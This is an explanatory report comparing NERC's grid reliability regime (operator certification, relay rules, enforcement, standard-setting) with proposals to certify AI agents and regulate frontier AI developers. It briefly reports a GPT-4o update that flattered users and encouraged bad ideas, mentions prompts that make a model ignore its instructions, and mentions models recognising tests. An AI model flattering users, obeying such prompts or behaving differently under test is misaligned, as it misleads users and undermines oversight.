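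A good process is stronger evidence of a sound result for relay settings than for language models. An engineer can calculate the right setting, and a colleague or neighbouring company can check the calculation. With a language model, the process can run as intended and still let a bad version through. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and encourage bad ideas. Automated tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Monitoring and the ability to reverse the update quickly limited the damage, but OpenAI had days to notice the problem, and the operators of an agent switching power lines might not.

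### The cost of not updating

All these remedies slow updates, which has its own risks. A frozen model could become outdated, as the relay settings at Niagara had by 1965. It might misread alarms from equipment the utility installed after the tests, or rely on demand patterns that no longer exist.

Security flaws are more urgent. Under another NERC standard, CIP-007-6, utilities have to evaluate security patches every 35 days and plan how to reduce the risk from any they haven't installed, according to The Art of Service's *NERC CIP NERCCIP-5*, a compliance guide. Much of the software around a model can be patched without changing the weights. But if an attacker found a prompt that made the model ignore its instructions, the fix might be a new version of the model. A four-month review would leave the old version exposed for most of that time.

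As soon as the utility learns of the flaw, it can limit the agent to preparing commands for an operator to approve, then restore the agent's authority once the new version has passed its tests. This way, it doesn't have to choose between a flawed version and an untested one. Limiting the voltage agent would cause little disruption, because the transformers' ordinary regulators could take over the same day. It would be much harder for a utility that had come to depend on the agent and no longer had enough operators to approve its commands.

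## Human operators as the grid's other precedent

Control-room operators have wider authority than any remedial action scheme, and nobody has studied in advance everything they might do. An operator interprets alarms, weather reports and phone messages, and can open almost any breaker in the utility's territory. Utilities trust operators because they pass an exam, train, take part in drills and follow strict rules for giving orders, and because those who perform badly can be removed. If these safeguards are enough for people, similar ones might justify giving authority to a general-purpose AI model, although engineers cannot read its logic as they can a relay's.

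### How operators qualify

NERC's standard PER-003-2 requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. NERC describes the aim as a workforce that meets "minimum qualifications". Candidates take an exam on subjects such as balancing supply and demand, protection, voltage control and emergencies, and operators keep their certificates by completing approved courses.

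The examination covers what operators everywhere need to know, and employers teach what is specific to their own control rooms. Under PER-005-2, each company lists the tasks its operators perform that matter for reliability, trains them on those tasks, and verifies that each operator can do the ones assigned to them. If a task changes, the company must verify its operators' ability to do it again within six months. Companies that control the most critical parts of the grid must also run emergency training on a simulator or similar technology.

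Certification alone has not been enough. NERC already had a certification exam in 2003, but after that year's blackout its investigators found that some operators lacked adequate training in recognising and responding to emergencies.

### Giving orders and cutting off customers

Operators give many of their orders by phone. COM-002-4 defines an "operating instruction" as a command to change or preserve the state of grid equipment, which excludes discussions of options. The person who receives a spoken instruction repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. This catches a misheard breaker number, such as "40" for "14", but not a clear order to open the wrong breaker.

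The standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable. Power stations and local utilities in that area must obey the operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal, or would breach equipment limits. Another standard, EOP-011, requires plans for disconnecting customers by hand.

Operators in Texas used this power on 15 February 2021, when a winter storm shut down power stations and frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which automatic load shedding starts there. ERCOT's operators ordered utilities to disconnect customers in stages, eventually cutting 20,000 megawatts of demand, and kept the grid from collapsing. They acted in time, with clearer instructions than Consolidated Edison's operator had in 1965.

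An employer can take an operator off the control desk after a serious mistake. NERC can also revoke an operator's certificate for reasons such as gross or repeated negligence or cheating on the exam.

A language model could not get a certificate under the present rules, however well it performed, because NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual" at a control centre. The definition doesn't prevent a utility from installing automatic equipment, but a model cannot serve as the system operator.

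### Who has made the comparison

Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, come closest to making this comparison in print. They work mainly at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies). They point out that NERC certifies operators and argue that the industry should also develop certification for generative AI. A model might have to pass the NERC examination, meet separate benchmarks for jobs such as contingency analysis, and undergo independent audits.

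They propose AI that supports operators. Nobody seems to have argued in print that the same route could justify letting a model act without approval. The case for that, and most of the objections below, are extrapolated from NERC's rules and research on AI.

### Language models on examinations

No one seems to have published a language model's score on the NERC examination. The broadest test of similar knowledge came from EPRI in December 2025. According to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, 94 specialists produced more than 2,100 questions and answers. EPRI (2025) first gave the models multiple-choice questions, then the same questions with web search, and finally open-ended questions with web search. Web search made little difference, but the open-ended questions made scores lower and more variable. Accuracy fell below 50 per cent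 in some cases.

Behr (2025) reported in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that OpenAI's GPT-5 did best and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are already dated. The difference in scores between question types may last longer, and it matters because NERC's examination is multiple choice, whereas operators in a real emergency aren't given four answers to choose from.

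*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 questions written to expose specific weaknesses. Some questions contained a false premise, and others tested whether a model would decline to answer when it should. The models got 39.35 per cent right overall, and only 21.75 per cent when checking whether a plan respected the grid's limits. Their answers improved significantly when they had a numerical solver or verified information about the network.

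The nuclear industry offers a closer parallel to an operator's licence. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model that a utility could run on one workstation with no network connection. They used 14 engineering fundamentals exams that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set for future reactor operators between 2015 and 2021. Human candidates needed 80 per cent to pass, with no rounding up.

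The original model scored 51.94 per cent and passed none of the papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the public question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model, and gave it handbook passages to consult. It scored 79.77 per cent and passed eight. The researchers had removed any training question that matched a test question word for word. But the examiners wrote some test questions by modifying old ones, and the originals could still be in the training set, so the score may be slightly too high.

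Eight passes out of 14 is about what chance would produce for a candidate who gets each question right with probability 0.8, since that candidate passes a 50-question exam about 58 per cent of the time. With three attempts, the same candidate would pass at least once about 93 per cent of the time. A developer can have a model take many exams in a day, so one pass would mean little unless the examiner controlled the attempts and counted them all.

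This examination also covers only general engineering. To get a licence, a person has to pass a written examination on the particular plant and an operating test as well, and Hwang and colleagues limit their claims accordingly.

### Language models on simulated grids

Tests on simulated grids are closer to an operating test, and their results vary widely. *Grid-Agent* (2025) gave six models control over switches, demand and other equipment on simulated networks with overloads or voltage problems. Several of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, solved every case. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano did worse, possibly because it almost never reduced customers' demand, even when that was essential.

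A different agent, GridDebugAgent, fully repaired only 17 of 39 simulated cases, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026). The researchers reran the simulation after the agent acted and counted the remaining violations, so a false claim of success did not count as a repair. Incomplete repairs also helped, and total violations fell from 497 to 237.

| Size of test grid | Cases fully repaired |
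|---|---|
| 14 buses (connection points) | 61.5% |
| 30 buses | 46.2% |
| 57 buses | 23.1% |

Larger grids needed more steps than the agent's budget allowed, so a bigger budget might raise the lower figures. But NREL's model of the western grid has 15,973 buses, and a result on 57 buses may not carry over.

*RestoreBench* (2026) tested models on 46 cases on a 118-bus grid for which the power-flow software could not find a solution. The model had to correct each case until the software could solve it. Agents that could use the simulator generally did better than a plain chatbot. Some failed attempts ended in invalid actions or ran out of time.

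These experiments used different faults, grids and models, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. Testing certified operators on the same cases would make the scores much easier to interpret.

### eGridGPT

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how NREL researchers would use a language model in a control room. An operator asks a question while live grid data streams in. The model suggests actions, and a digital twin simulates them. The system discards any that could cause serious disruption. The operator chooses from the rest, and the model cannot carry out its own suggestions.

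The base models are open, so a utility can run them on its own premises to comply with NERC's security standards. NREL planned to train them on power engineering, then operating procedures, and finally each utility's records. The report lists the NERC examination as a benchmark but includes no score.

Its one experiment tested a much more modest task than operating a grid. Planning engineers and control rooms often use different names for the same equipment, and matching the two lists can take staff several weeks. A small language model, Mistral 7B, produced a match in under a minute. A simulation built on that match closely reproduced the power flow and frequency from the control room's own model during one event.

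By December 2025 the laboratory was describing a tool for sorting floods of alarms. In an example from Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, the software detects overloaded lines and falling frequency, and asks the operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to change the output of power stations. The slides also call for more automation in future control rooms, especially during emergencies.

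Operators have the least time to consider each question during an emergency. The laboratory estimates that a Texas control room could have received over 100,000 alarms a day during the 2021 storm, compared with about 1,000 normally. If the software turned even one in 100 of those alarms into a question, the operator would have to answer 1,000 a day, or about one every minute and a half. The operator would answer many of them without much thought, so their approval would offer little protection.

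### What an examiner can assume about a person

An examination can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about the candidate. Someone who can explain how to restore a line after a storm can almost certainly read a badly worded note, notice when two messages contradict each other, and understand that a crew on the line could die. NERC does not have to test these abilities, and most people who lack them would never reach the examination.

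A language model can have knowledge but lack judgement. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which GPT-4 passed the US medical licensing examination and reportedly scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar examination, and they regard such results as meaningful evidence of expertise. But no US state licensed GPT-4 to practise medicine, and PS-HalluBench includes false-premise questions because a model can know a subject and still accept a mistake in the question.

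An examiner could respond by testing what human operators' certificates take for granted. A model's examination would then need to include contradictory alarms, planted instructions, missing data and orders it ought to refuse. A model can be tested more extensively than a person, because it can run thousands of simulator shifts while a person might manage a few dozen in a career. Most of the usual limits on testing still apply, including the possibility that the model recognises that it is being tested.

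A certificate for an AI model could also cover many control rooms. Choi and colleagues count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States. If one model worked in all of them, its developer could correct a mistake everywhere at once, whereas operators have to learn from one another's mistakes through reports and training. But copies of a model may also fail together. Removing the model after a serious error would leave desks empty across the country unless utilities had kept enough trained staff to take over, so a regulator would find it much harder to order than the removal of one operator.

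### Autonomy certificates

A certificate for machines would have to record different things from a human operator's certificate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an "autonomy certificate", which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The paper defines five levels by what the user does: operate, collaborate, advise, approve or observe. At the top level, the user can only watch the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch.

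The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays at or below the stated level. An outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. That body could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

| | NERC operator certificate | Proposed autonomy certificate |
|---|---|---|
| States | A person's minimum competence | An agent's maximum autonomy |
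| Evidence | Examination, followed by the employer's training and checks | Autonomy case and the issuer's private tests |
| Needs renewal | Every three years | Whenever the agent or its surroundings change |
| After a serious failure | NERC can revoke it | The proposal sets out no procedure |

An agent could therefore hold a valid certificate and still be bad at its job. The certificate would show that the agent asks before opening a breaker, but not that it picks the right one. Feng and colleagues accept this division and suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case.

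"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes "assisted evaluations", which measure how much help an agent needs. Suppose a utility wants 95 of 100 simulated switching jobs done correctly. The agent manages 88 alone, 93 when a person approves or rejects its important steps, and 97 when the person also gives advice. Because it meets the target only with advice, it would rate as level three, with the user as a consultant. A utility could use this method to decide how many staff an agent needs.

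The evaluation fits poorly, though, with Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An agent that improved enough to do 95 of 100 jobs correctly on its own would rate as fully autonomous, and the rating would not show whether any of its five errors had blacked out a town. For grid work, the utility would need to set the pass mark by the harm each error could do.

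### Who answers for a mistake

The eGridGPT report keeps a person in the final decision partly because the system is "not legally accountable". Operators make decisions knowing that they can lose their jobs or certificates and that they have to explain those decisions to investigators. A company can withdraw or retrain a model, but neither threat gives the model the stake a person has in avoiding a mistake.

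Utilities have let relays cut off customers for a century, though a relay can't be held accountable. The people who chose its settings and the company that owns it answer for what it does. Investigators can likewise ask a remedial action scheme's designers and the reliability coordinator why they thought its action was safe. Accountability therefore doesn't require a person to approve each action, as long as someone could have foreseen what the machine would do.

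If a general-purpose model caused a blackout, the utility could say it relied on the developer's tests, and the developer could say it never approved the model for switching power lines. A contract could assign the cost of the blackout in advance, but it could not help either party predict the decision that caused it.

A utility could instead make the operator on duty answer for whatever the agent does. That is reasonable if the agent makes a few proposals an hour and the operator has time to check them. If it acts every few seconds, the operator takes the blame for decisions that nobody in the control room could have reviewed. A company that wanted an agent to work at that speed would have to have a senior manager sign the decision to allow it and the limits on what the agent could do.

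## How grid reliability rules became mandatory

Before June 2007, American utilities faced no federal penalty for breaking NERC's rules. By then they had already let relays, load-shedding programmes, automatic generation control and remedial action schemes act on their own. Enforceable standards for reviewing those schemes, changing relay settings and training operators came after most of this automation was in use. Congress passed the law that made the standards enforceable two years after the 2003 blackout, although the industry had been asking for such a law since the late 1990s.

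### Rules by peer pressure

In 1962 utilities set up an informal committee to write operating guides for the lines that connected them. After the 1965 blackout the Federal Power Commission recommended something more organised, and in 1968 the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC. Members submitted criteria, and the council turned them into voluntary rules. According to First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

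Self-interest could do much to keep the grid reliable while nearly every utility was a regulated monopoly. Macey, Welton and Wiseman explain in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that such a company could charge its customers for reliability equipment and earn a return on the spending. It also had a reason to watch neighbouring utilities, since their failures could spread to its own system. Competition weakened both incentives in the 1990s. A company could now lose business by spending more than its rivals, and a neighbouring utility might be one of them.

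In December 1997 a panel advising NERC recommended turning it into a body that could enforce its standards under federal oversight, much as stock exchanges police their members under the Securities and Exchange Commission. A government task force reached similar conclusions. In February 1999 NERC's board approved a draft law, with support from utilities, large electricity customers and the energy trader Enron. Several bills to restructure the electricity industry included the text, but Congress passed none of them. The most contested parts concerned the powers of regional bodies and the balance between state and federal authority.

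### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout began in northern Ohio. Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m. on 14 August, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall, and disconnected. Each was carrying less than its rated load. Their power moved onto other lines, and smaller lines started to fail. FirstEnergy's operators, whose alarms had stopped working, did nothing to reduce the load.

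Just before 4.06 p.m. a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, although there was no short circuit on it. The relay was a backup that measured impedance, the ratio of voltage to current, to detect faults far beyond the end of its own line. A heavy overload can produce a similar reading to one of those distant faults. For example, if the ratio is normally 100 and the relay trips below 50, doubling the current while the voltage drops by a tenth lowers the ratio to 45, and the relay disconnects the line without a fault.

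Similar relays then opened lines in Ohio and Michigan, and within about seven minutes the blackout had reached New York and Ontario. It affected more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, and cost about $10 billion.

Investigators found that companies had broken NERC's rules and that these violations had contributed directly to the blackout. FirstEnergy, for example, had not returned its grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line. NERC could publish these findings but could not fine the companies.

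Enforcing existing standards would not have fixed the relay problem, because NERC then had no standard for how much load a relay must tolerate before it trips. NERC asked owners to check their backup relays in 2004. FERC approved a mandatory standard, PRC-023, in March 2010, more than six years after the blackout.

### The 2005 Act

The Energy Policy Act, signed on 8 August 2005, added a section on reliability to the Federal Power Act. The section's wording was almost exactly what NERC had proposed in 1999. Under the law, FERC was to certify one organisation to write and enforce standards, and it chose NERC in 2006.

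NERC submitted 107 standards, most of them based on its voluntary rules. FERC approved 83 on 16 March 2007, and they became enforceable that June. It left others pending, including three on remedial action schemes, because they relied on procedures that regional bodies were to write later and that NERC had not supplied. FERC called these "fill-in-the-blank" standards.

### Who has to comply

The law covers the "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, which includes the high-voltage network and the power stations it depends on but not local distribution lines. Transmission lines are usually covered if they operate at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC keeps a register that sorts companies by function, such as transmission owner, generator operator or balancing authority, and each standard lists the functions it applies to. NERC can also register a smaller company if it is important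 enough to reliability, and a company that disagrees can appeal. The register held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies for years, and grew to more than 1,800 when FERC pushed NERC to add owners of wind, solar and battery plants.

The register does not include equipment makers. When FERC ordered a standard on the security of utilities' supply chains in 2016, it said the standard must not impose duties directly on suppliers. A utility that buys a faulty relay or an unreliable AI model still has to meet the standards, and it has to get anything it needs from the maker through a contract.

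The word "user" is harder to define. In 2006 NERC proposed a definition that might have left out a large factory drawing power directly from the high-voltage grid. FERC rejected it because such a customer could affect reliability. First and Faugust call this decision "perhaps prescient", because data centres have become customers of this kind.

### How industry writes and votes on a standard

Anyone can propose a standard. An industry-elected committee decides whether to start a project, industry volunteers write a draft, and NERC posts it for comment. Companies and other interested parties then vote in up to ten groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. Under NERC's long-standing rules, at least three-quarters of those who signed up for the ballot must take part, and average support across the groups must reach two-thirds.

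Averaging support by group stops the largest group from deciding the result alone. In a simplified ballot with three groups, 90 of 100 transmission owners, 20 of 40 generators and 8 of 20 large customers vote yes. That is 118 of 160 votes, or 74 per cent. But support within the groups is 90, 50 and 40 per cent, which averages 60 per cent, so the standard fails.

A standard that passes goes to NERC's independent board and then to FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a given subject by a set date. If the industry keeps voting down a standard FERC has ordered, NERC's board has a special procedure for resolving the deadlock.

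FERC often approves a standard while ordering NERC to fix a problem with it. In March 2026 it approved 11 cybersecurity standards that allow for virtualised systems, in which one physical computer runs several software-only ones. But it objected to a phrase that would have let a utility decide for itself that its equipment could not meet a requirement and choose another protection instead. Under the older rules, a utility had to apply for such an exception. FERC told NERC to set criteria for using the new exception, require utilities to report each use, and send FERC an annual summary. NERC could do this by changing the standards, its procedures or its guidance.

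### What a requirement contains

Each requirement comes with details on what an auditor should look for and how serious a breach is. One example is the rule in TOP-001 on checking the grid's condition, which addresses one of the failures of 2003.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The transmission operator must ensure that an assessment of the grid's present and possible conditions takes place at least every 30 minutes |
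| Measure | Evidence of this, such as dated computer logs or checklists |
| Violation risk factor | High, because a breach could directly contribute to a cascading blackout |
| Time horizon | Real-time operations, meaning the company has an hour or less to put things right |
| Severity level | From "lower" for one missed assessment in a day to "severe" for four or more |

The risk factor and severity level set the starting range for a penalty, and the time horizon can raise or lower it. Reliability coordinators have the same 30-minute duty under another standard. In 2003 the regional coordinator's analysis was unavailable for nearly four hours, which would count as severe today unless the coordinator had arranged another way to make the assessments.

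The rule does not specify any software, so a utility could use a machine-learning program for the assessment and the auditor would ask for the same logs. This keeps the rule from going out of date, but a log showing an assessment every 30 minutes is weak evidence that the assessments were any good.

### Audits, self-reports and penalties

Six regional bodies, including WECC in the West, do most of the checking. They audit companies, make spot checks, investigate disturbances and receive companies' reports of their own violations. When a regional body finds a violation, it assesses the risk, and NERC reviews any penalty before sending it to FERC. FERC can approve or change the penalty, send the case back, or start its own action.

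In 2025 the legal maximum penalty was $1,584,648 per violation per day, though NERC's guidelines set a limit of $1,291,894. Few penalties come near that. Enforcement used to require a long written record for every violation, however small, but has moved towards focusing on the serious ones. Companies can often close minor violations without a penalty by fixing them.

The larger penalties tend to follow blackouts. After the 2011 blackout in the Southwest, the Imperial Irrigation District agreed to a $12 million penalty, most of which it could spend improving its own grid. The threat of an audit also gives companies a reason to keep good records and report their own mistakes before somebody else finds them.

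### Three sets of rules and how long they took

| Step | Remedial action schemes (PRC-012-2) | Virtualised systems | Large computing loads, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Under way by 2015 | Project opened in 2016 | Project opened 18 March 2026 |
| Filed with FERC | 5 August 2016 | 10 July 2024 | November 2026 |
| Approved | 20 September 2017 | March 2026 | Expected in early 2027 |
| In force | 1 January 2021 | 1 July 2028, or earlier if a utility chooses | Not yet settled |

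PRC-012-2, which covers remedial action schemes, took about 13 months to get from filing to approval, and utilities then had more than three years to prepare. But FERC had left the earlier versions pending since 2007, so the country went more than ten years without an enforceable rule on reviewing these schemes before they went into service. Two weaker standards in force during that time required owners to list their schemes and report misoperations. Even an earlier rule might not have led to a review of the San Onofre scheme before the 2011 blackout, because the western regional body did not yet class it as a remedial action scheme.

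NERC's project on virtualised systems was eight years old when NERC filed the standards, and FERC took another 20 months to approve them. Ordinary businesses had been running virtual machines for years. The new rules mostly remove obstacles to using them, such as change-control rules written for software that stays on one particular server, and do not require anyone to adopt them. The four years between filing and the final compliance date are about twice the lifetime of the AI models that providers have recently retired.

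*Large computing loads.* The third case moved much faster. In July 2024 about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia dropped off the grid after a series of faults on one line. Many of the data centres had equipment that counted voltage dips and automatically switched to backup power after several in quick succession. Each owner was protecting its own computers, but together they left the grid with a large surplus of power.

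These customers were outside NERC's register. In April 2026 NERC drafted an alert with steps on modelling, monitoring and protection for use while it wrote standards (NERC, 2026). That month it also proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity", for sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

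On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first of these standards by 31 December. NERC had told FERC in March that it meant to file by then, so the order made that date binding but didn't speed up the plan. FERC said it wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

The standards passed their final ballot by 15 October. By then they covered only computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The October version would exclude a 30-megawatt data centre that met April's proposed threshold.

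NERC met the deadline. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reported on 2 December that NERC had submitted its proposal in November, about eight months after the project began. That was earlier than PJM (2026), the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had projected in July, when its timetable put even the NERC board's vote in December.

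Eight months is quick for this system. FERC ordered new rules for solar, wind and battery plants in October 2023, and NERC did not file the second of three batches until 4 November 2025, according to FERC (2026). The computing-load project had some advantages. NERC had recorded several disturbances that these loads had caused or worsened, the Energy Secretary had been pressing FERC for action on large loads since October 2025, and NERC split the work into phases.

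The split also delayed the hardest part, the technical standards. Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, expected FERC to approve the first standards in early 2027, with the technical ones to follow. One of these covers how a data centre must behave during a grid disturbance, the problem that appeared in Virginia in 2024. NERC has until 1 March 2027 to send FERC a plan for that work.

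## Whether a body like NERC could oversee AI autonomy

Several American proposals would put advanced AI under a supervised self-regulatory organisation like NERC. Most since mid-2026 borrow more from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Either approach could give AI developers common safety rules. But the proposals mainly concern whether a company may release a model, and they largely leave open what its customers may let the model do without asking.

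### From NERC to a "frontier AI regulatory organization"

In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the cybersecurity policy adviser Christopher Covino recommended NERC as a model for regulating AI developers. The US Senate's plans at the time covered organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and he wanted rules for developers too. He doubted that Congress would create an agency to regulate them. An industry body under federal supervision seemed more achievable to him, since Republicans had just sponsored a bill, with the industry's support, to create one for water utilities' cybersecurity. Covino expected AI developers to prefer no new rules but eventually to accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. He also warned that nobody was ready for it yet, and that the grid's system had taken decades to develop.

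Two years later, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) put NERC first among its precedents, which also include FINRA and state bar associations. The paper proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, for companies that have developed one of the most capable models. It would work in stages:

1. Each developer publishes its own safety framework, which sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and plans for incidents.
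2. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer attests (formally declares) to the FARO that it followed its framework and tested the model properly.
3. Once a year, a professional audit firm checks whether the developer kept to its framework, and reports confidentially to the FARO.
4. When the FARO has adopted technical standards, auditors examine the models themselves against those standards.

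Until the fourth stage, auditors would be checking each company against rules it wrote, so a company with undemanding rules could pass every year. The auditors would also work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could fix problems before they finalised their report. Google presents this as a starting point but gives no date for moving beyond it.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a body closer to FINRA than to NERC. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deploying models in the United States. Days later, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026),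 that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design.

| | NERC | Google's FARO | Thomas's FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Users, owners and operators of the grid | Developers of frontier models | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations |
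| Who writes the rules | Industry volunteers; companies vote | Each developer at first, the FARO later | The body's technical staff; a board with an independent majority approves |
| Who checks | Regional bodies | Professional audit firms | The body's own examiners |
| Check before use | The reliability coordinator approves each new remedial action scheme | The developer attests that it followed its framework | The model must pass safety tests, even for internal use |
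| Supervisor's power over rules | FERC can approve a rule, return it or order a new one | A federal agency has the final veto | An agency approves every rule and can write its own if the body fails to |

Google's proposal is closer to NERC mainly in the order in which it lists its examples. Thomas counts it among the FINRA designs, and both models have industry funding and a supervising agency. The important differences are in the tests, the examiners and the supervisor's powers, and Thomas asks for much more in all three.

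Supporters of both want to end improvised regulation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. An earlier Lawfare article gives the longer-term reason that AI risk is a collective action problem. A developer that takes more care than its rivals may fall behind, so each has a reason to want rules that bind everyone.

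### Who the rules would bind

NERC's standards bind utilities, not the makers of their equipment. A body closely modeled on NERC would therefore regulate only the companies that use AI agents, not those that develop them. Covino finds this approach unbalanced, comparing it to regulating the driver but not the car maker.

His comparison works better if the AI developer stands for a power company and its customer for a hospital that buys electricity. This fits models that customers reach over the internet, because the developer operates them as well as making them. It runs them on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, change the software and switch the model off. The comparison fails for models with published weights, since a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Thomas would treat these separately, with the supervising agency keeping a register of open models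 that had passed its tests. A company running one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

Even when the developer runs the model, the customer chooses which tools and logins an agent gets. If a utility gives a certified model an ordinary operator's login to its control system, the developer may have kept every promise in its safety framework and may not know that the customer runs a grid. A body that binds only developers could not act on the utility's choice, and NERC would have no power over the developer.

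### Frequency and benchmarks

NERC can base some of its rules on physical quantities. In the Texas emergency of February 2021, anyone with a good meter could tell how close the grid was to automatic load shedding. There is no comparable measurement of how safe an AI model is. Nguyen and colleagues add that models soon reach top scores on the available benchmarks, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that no industry standards exist for how test results should change a company's deployment of a model.

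The first difficulty is deciding which models count as "frontier". The usual threshold of 10^26 operations in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations on better data could be more capable than one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, yet only the second would come under the rules. Google calls such thresholds both too broad and too narrow and accepts this one only as a placeholder. Thomas wants the supervising agency to choose its replacement, because member companies would be tempted to set one that suits them.

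In defense of the comparison, many NERC standards also govern procedure. The relay coordination rule requires owners to have a process for choosing settings but doesn't prescribe the settings. An AI body could begin in the same way, as Google suggests. But a bad relay process leaves evidence, because relays record what they did and NERC can count how often they operate wrongly and how often bad settings are the cause. Without a similar record of AI failures, a regulator could not tell whether the developers with the best procedures on paper also had the safest models. Several bills in Congress would require incident reports, which could start to build such a record.

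### Industry capture and FERC's weak hand

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Macey and colleagues list conditions under which self-regulation can work, including technical expertise, a reason for companies to police themselves fairly, and goals that match the government's. They think NERC could claim to meet these conditions when regulated monopolies ran the industry, but no longer meets them. Its members know conventional power stations well, but that knowledge applies less easily to batteries and flexible demand. Rules written around conventional plants favour the companies that own them. Macey and colleagues want more direct government oversight of NERC.

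AI developers clearly have the expertise to police one another, but they have less reason to do so than the old utilities had. A badly run utility could black out its neighbours, while an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident. Thomas sees rivalry as an advantage because rules cost some companies more than others, so usually at least one company will want a particular rule enforced. That seems right when costs are uneven, but if a rule costs every developer about the same, they all gain by keeping it weak.

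Companies could also support rules that hurt newcomers. Steele writes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that the critical challenge is to regulate AI without locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. He would allow a self-regulatory body only as part of a larger framework. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has similarly warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

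Thomas relies mainly on the board to prevent capture. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If one public governor came to side with industry, the board would split 11 to 11, and a second would give industry control. Nguyen and colleagues call this gradual shift "composition drift". Thomas would require new governors to win separate majorities of the industry governors and the independent ones. This would keep out candidates whom either side distrusts, but it would also let industry veto its own overseers.

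Thomas also wants the AI industry body to have a stronger supervisor than NERC has. A self-regulatory body has an incentive to write only the minimum its statute requires. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a subject, but Thomas points out that it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. Under his plan, the AI supervisor could set a deadline for a rule and write the rule itself if the industry body failed. FERC's recent record does not show whether this power is necessary. NERC met FERC's December 2026 deadline for its first data-centre standards, but it had already planned to file by then.

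Thomas does borrow one part of NERC directly, its technical committee of industry experts, which can raise new risks with the board. His version would bring together a designated safety officer from each developer, possibly licensed by the new body. An officer overruled inside the company could then turn to colleagues at other developers and go directly to the new body's board.

### Public power in private hands

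An August 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that copying FINRA would probably produce a federal regulator under another name. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. The private bodies survived, but the government made more and more of the decisions.

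The Constitution also limits private regulators, because Congress generally cannot give a private group power to coerce others without government oversight. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion is a severe penalty because few brokers can do business outside FINRA. An AI body that could block a model's release would have similar power over a developer that had spent billions of dollars on the model.

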